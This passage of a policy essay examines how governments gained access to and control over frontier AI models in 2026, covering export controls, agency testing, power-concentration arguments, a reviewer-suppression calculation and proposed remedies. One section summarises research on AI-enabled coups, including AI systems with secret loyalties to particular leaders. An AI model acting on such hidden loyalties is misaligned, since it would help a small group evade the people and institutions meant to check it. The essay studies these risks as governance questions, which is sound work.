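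The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the June episode turned the framework into licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. That may overstate what the order requires, since a company can still refuse to take part. But it fairly describes how a company would see its choices after June, because it now knows what the Commerce Department can do to a model whose release officials dislike. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

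### The case for sharing with the state

The best argument for involving governments is that somebody has to decide whether a dangerous model is safe to release, and elected governments have a better claim to decide than companies do. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI alone judged whether its repairs were good enough. Transformer argues that no developer should make that decision. Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislatures can overrule it, but most people affected by a release have no say over a company's board.

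Governments also have staff and facilities that nobody else has. To check whether a model can describe a working weapon, a tester has to know the correct answer, which may be a state secret, so a nonprofit can't always judge a model's replies. The NSA knows which software flaws foreign spies are exploiting, and it had cleared staff and closed networks decades before frontier AI.

A government can act on what it learns, too. METR can tell the public that a safeguard has failed, but it can't halt a release, prosecute a thief or warn every hospital. Executive Order 14409 also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies are supposed to find software flaws together and coordinate repairs. It directs officials to help local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Someone needs to spread these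 tools, since in the spring of 2026 the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview while CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, reportedly had no access.

These are good reasons for giving a government access and some power to intervene, but they don't support secret rules. A War on the Rocks article makes a more convincing case for state authority. It argues that the United States needs the kind of review body that the June order disclaims, because unpredictable pauses push customers towards Chinese models. A licensing office with published criteria would have more formal power than the current framework but less freedom to use it arbitrarily.

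### The case that control only changes hands

Louise Marie Hurel's 2026 RUSI commentary, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, applies the security-studies concept of securitisation. Officials securitise an issue when they present it as a threat so urgent that a small circle must handle it without the usual political debate and disclosure. Hurel, who also worked on RUSI's list of access risks, accepts that frontier AI deserves some of this attention and that government access is neither new nor necessarily illegitimate, but she objects to settling the terms of access in private.

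Hurel expects this to have three consequences. Access will fragment, because each company and government sets its own conditions. Other countries will be shut out and will invest in their own models or adopt open ones, many of them Chinese. Most important here, governments will be able to capture the companies, because each developer negotiates alone and officials can press them one at a time. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hurel points out that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access. A company that cooperates may gain contracts and an advantage over its rivals, so it has reasons not to complain.

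Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, see serious risks in both permissive and restrictive access. Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, and the developer can no longer see how they use it. But policies that are too restrictive could centralise power, because only the groups that officials or companies approve would gain the benefits and influence that come with access. They give this second risk only a few sentences and stress that there is very little evidence about the effects of access decisions in either direction.

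Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, develops the argument much further. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do these people's work, a leader could manage without them. The paper warns about AI systems loyal to particular leaders, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with sole access to powerful capabilities. A government that received a model with unmatched hacking abilities before everyone else would come close to having such sole access. The paper recommends that several institutions share access and that firm rules govern how officials may use the systems.

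In another Forethought piece, from 2024, Hadshar, Davidson and William MacAskill consider whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build human-level AI into one project. A merger might stop Western companies from racing one another, and one project might be easier to guard, but it would be a more attractive target for spies and might make China race harder. They are unsure how these effects balance out. They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power, because competing companies would no longer check one another, and the government and the developer would no longer be separate enough to check each other. Government testing stops well short of a merger, but the argument applies more as governments and developers get closer.

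Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related case in 2025 against training human-level AI in secret. He argued that secrecy would leave a few safety specialists to judge whether the system was under control, working among people with every reason to press ahead. It would also give a few leaders enormous power before the rest of society knew the system existed. Briefing the president would let slightly more people know, but it would still exclude the wider scientific community and the people whose job is to constrain a president.

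These arguments are mostly about systems more capable than today's, and the events of 2026 test only part of them. The June controls show that one official can cut off allies and customers by letter, but they ended in under three weeks, and the government did not take over the models. Open models also limit how far anyone can monopolise the use of released models. The Chinese company DeepSeek says its open V4 model is three to six months behind the leaders. That limit doesn't apply to a model that a developer keeps inside the company and shows only to an intelligence agency, which is the situation that most worries Forethought and Kokotajlo.

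### Knowing, using, vetoing and punishing

Much of the disagreement comes from treating access as a single thing. Sharing can affect four kinds of power, and it may spread some while concentrating others.

| Power | What its holder can do | What happened to it under the US arrangements of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Find out what a model can do and how it behaves | Spread from companies to several federal agencies, and less to the public once CAISI stopped publishing |
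| Using | Run the model for one's own purposes | Spread to agencies and selected partners; foreign users lost it for a time |
| Vetoing | Stop a release, or stop someone else's use | Moved partly from companies to the Commerce Department |
| Punishing those who speak | Take away a person's clearance, contract or job, or prosecute her | Companies kept theirs, and secret tests gave the government more |

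A hypothetical scheme shows how the first and last can move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer that has kept its findings about faulty monitoring to itself admits five reviewers, each with a separate contract and employer. A reviewer who speaks without permission may lose her access and perhaps her job, but the other four are unaffected. The government then classifies the study and requires all five to hold clearances. They can now see more, including intelligence about who might exploit the fault, and officials at several agencies read their report.

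Knowledge has spread, because six organisations and several agencies now know what only one company used to know. But one office can end the work of all five reviewers, much as the Atomic Energy Commission ended Oppenheimer's, and can do so for reasons they never see. A reviewer who speaks may also face prosecution. The scheme would look more open than before on an organisation chart, but it would be much easier to stop bad news getting out.

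### How much one authority can suppress

Suppose the monitoring fault is serious, and each of the five reviewers has a 30% chance of telling the public about it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five keep quiet is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. The chance that at least one tells the public is about 83%.

Suppose one authority can silence all five reviewers and does so half the time. The chance that the public hears falls from 83% to about 42%. The table compares other arrangements, assuming that each authority silences the reviewers under it half the time, independently of the others.

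| Arrangement | Chance that at least one reviewer speaks |
|---|---|
| Five reviewers, and nobody can silence them | 83% |
| Five reviewers under one authority | 42% |
| Ten reviewers under one authority | 49% |
| Three reviewers under one authority, two under another | 50% |
| Five reviewers, each under a different authority | 56% |
| Four reviewers under one authority, and one whom nobody can silence | 57% |

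Adding reviewers under the same authority helps very little. Even a thousand of them couldn't raise the figure above 50%. Moving one reviewer beyond the authority's reach helps about as much as putting each of the five under a different authority. A designer with a limited budget should therefore place at least one competent reviewer beyond the authority's reach before paying for a larger team.

The authority may not need to silence anyone. If the threat alone reduces each reviewer's chance of speaking from 30% to 10%, the chance that at least one speaks falls to 41%, almost the same as if the authority actually silenced them half the time. A later inquiry would find no evidence of suppression, because nobody would have suppressed anything.

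The numbers are invented, and two of the assumptions make the schemes look more effective than they would be. Reviewers who see the same evidence and talk to one another won't decide independently, so having five of them adds less protection than the calculation suggests. An authority is also likely to silence people more often when the news is worse for it. If it did so 90% of the time for its most embarrassing failures, the chance of disclosure would fall to about 8%. The calculation also leaves out the harm that could come from letting all five reviewers publish anything at once, since a reviewer can be wrong or can reveal a flaw that attackers then exploit.

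### Which remedies would work

#### Several agencies

The June order involves the Treasury, the NSA, CISA, the Commerce Department and several White House officials. This improves the government's knowledge, since a specialist at one agency may notice what another has missed. It does much less to divide the government's other powers, because the NSA's director makes the key decision and all these bodies answer to the president, who can make them act as one whenever he cares enough about the result. In the autumn he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. CAISI's staff have also been asked to report informally to the White House, which would further concentrate control. American states are more independent. California has its own frontier AI law, SB 53, and the president can't dismiss the state officials who enforce it.

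#### Legislatures and courts

Legislators control budgets and can call witnesses, and some want to find the government's mistakes. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raises reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings, and Budd belongs to the president's party. But a letter can't compel a reply. A law could require the testing centre to send every evaluation to majority and opposition members of the relevant committees at the same time.

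Members of Congress are unusually hard to silence. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting and put them in its record, and the Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the Constitution protected him and his aide from questioning about it. A senator who has seen the evidence therefore fits the earlier calculation's case of a reviewer who can't be silenced. But few senators can judge a training log, so they would need technical staff, who are easier to punish.

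Courts are better at stopping an abuse of the veto than at bringing out hidden findings. Just Security predicts that judges would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. In the June letter, the department relied on existing export law instead, and the letter had much the same effect for 18 days before any court had decided whether it was lawful. Because Lutnick withdrew the controls, a court may never decide. A law could limit such orders to a week or two unless a judge confirms them, as judges already do with many emergency orders. It should also let reviewers challenge the loss of a clearance, since courts currently give them very little help.

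#### Allied states

Foreign testers offer the most independence from an American administration. Britain's institute has its own budget and publication policy, and the US government can't fire its staff and would find it harder to prosecute them. If one government suppresses a finding, another may publish it.

The US government can cut off an ally's access. The June controls cut off allied governments, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, which points out that American policy demands that no vendor be able to do the same to the United States. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also covered cyber defenders from partner countries. Allies could ask for a treaty or a standing licence that guarantees their testers access and requires either side to give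 notice before ending it. Allies also have interests of their own. A British government that wants American companies to invest in Britain may be reluctant to embarrass them, and intelligence partners often agree not to publish what they learn from one another.

#### Public disclosure of capabilities

A developer or a government can disclose what a model can do without explaining how it was built. Kokotajlo has long pressed for this kind of openness. Readers of the British findings on GPT-5.5, for example, learned how capable the model was and how quickly experts got past its safeguards. None of that would help a rival train a better model. Of all the remedies, this one spreads knowledge furthest, and no authority can take that knowledge back.

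Some capability findings are also dangerous to publish, such as a report that a model can find flaws in a particular kind of hospital equipment. These should stay private until the flaws are fixed, as with any other security flaw. But the US government could keep the questions in its classified benchmark secret and still publish a list of the models that have crossed the threshold.

Hurel would add published criteria for what triggers a review and who counts as a trusted partner. She also asks whether a cyber review needs at least 30 days or whether that was just what could be negotiated. Formal standards take years, so she proposes agreeing on a few disclosure rules first. Published criteria would help companies as well as the public, because a developer could cite a common rule when officials asked for more than it allowed.

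#### Expiry dates

Secrecy tends to last because someone has to act to end it. The US government kept JASON's 1967 report on nuclear weapons in Vietnam secret for 35 years. American officials who classify a document normally have to set a date for its release, usually within ten years and at most 25, but even ten years is far too long for AI. By RAND's figure, the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, so a two-year-old recipe needs about eight times as much computing as a current one.

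A scheme could make findings about how AI models behave public after 90 days, and training methods public after two or three years. Anyone who wanted to keep them secret longer would have to give written reasons to an official outside the agency that imposed the secrecy. Expiry dates do little to stop a dangerous release next month, but they discourage officials from burying findings that the public can expect to read while those officials are still in office. They won't suit information that stays dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon.

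### More recipients, more places to steal from

The obvious objection to these remedies is that each additional recipient gives thieves another place to try. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a recipe to theft, and it gives copies to two agencies, a congressional committee and an allied institute, each with the same 2% chance. The chance that a thief gets the recipe from at least one of the five rises to nearly 10%. Governments also have secrets stolen. From 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and the WannaCry attack of 2017 used one of them to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

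This is a strong objection to copying recipes and weights, but most of the remedies don't require copying them. Only two of the four powers, knowing and using, give a thief a new target. The law could require two officials from different branches of government to approve a reviewer's removal, or let her appeal to a judge, without revealing to anyone how to train a model. A judge ruling on a redaction needs to see only a few paragraphs. The committee and the allied institute can do much of their work with test results and the ability to query a model on the developer's own servers. If nothing more is shared, the chance of losing the recipe stays close to 2%.

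The objection is hardest to answer when a government needs its own copy of a model, for example because it won't send classified test questions to a company's machines. In that case one well-guarded copy is safer than five, and the agency holding it should have to send its results, but not the copy, to people it can't dismiss.
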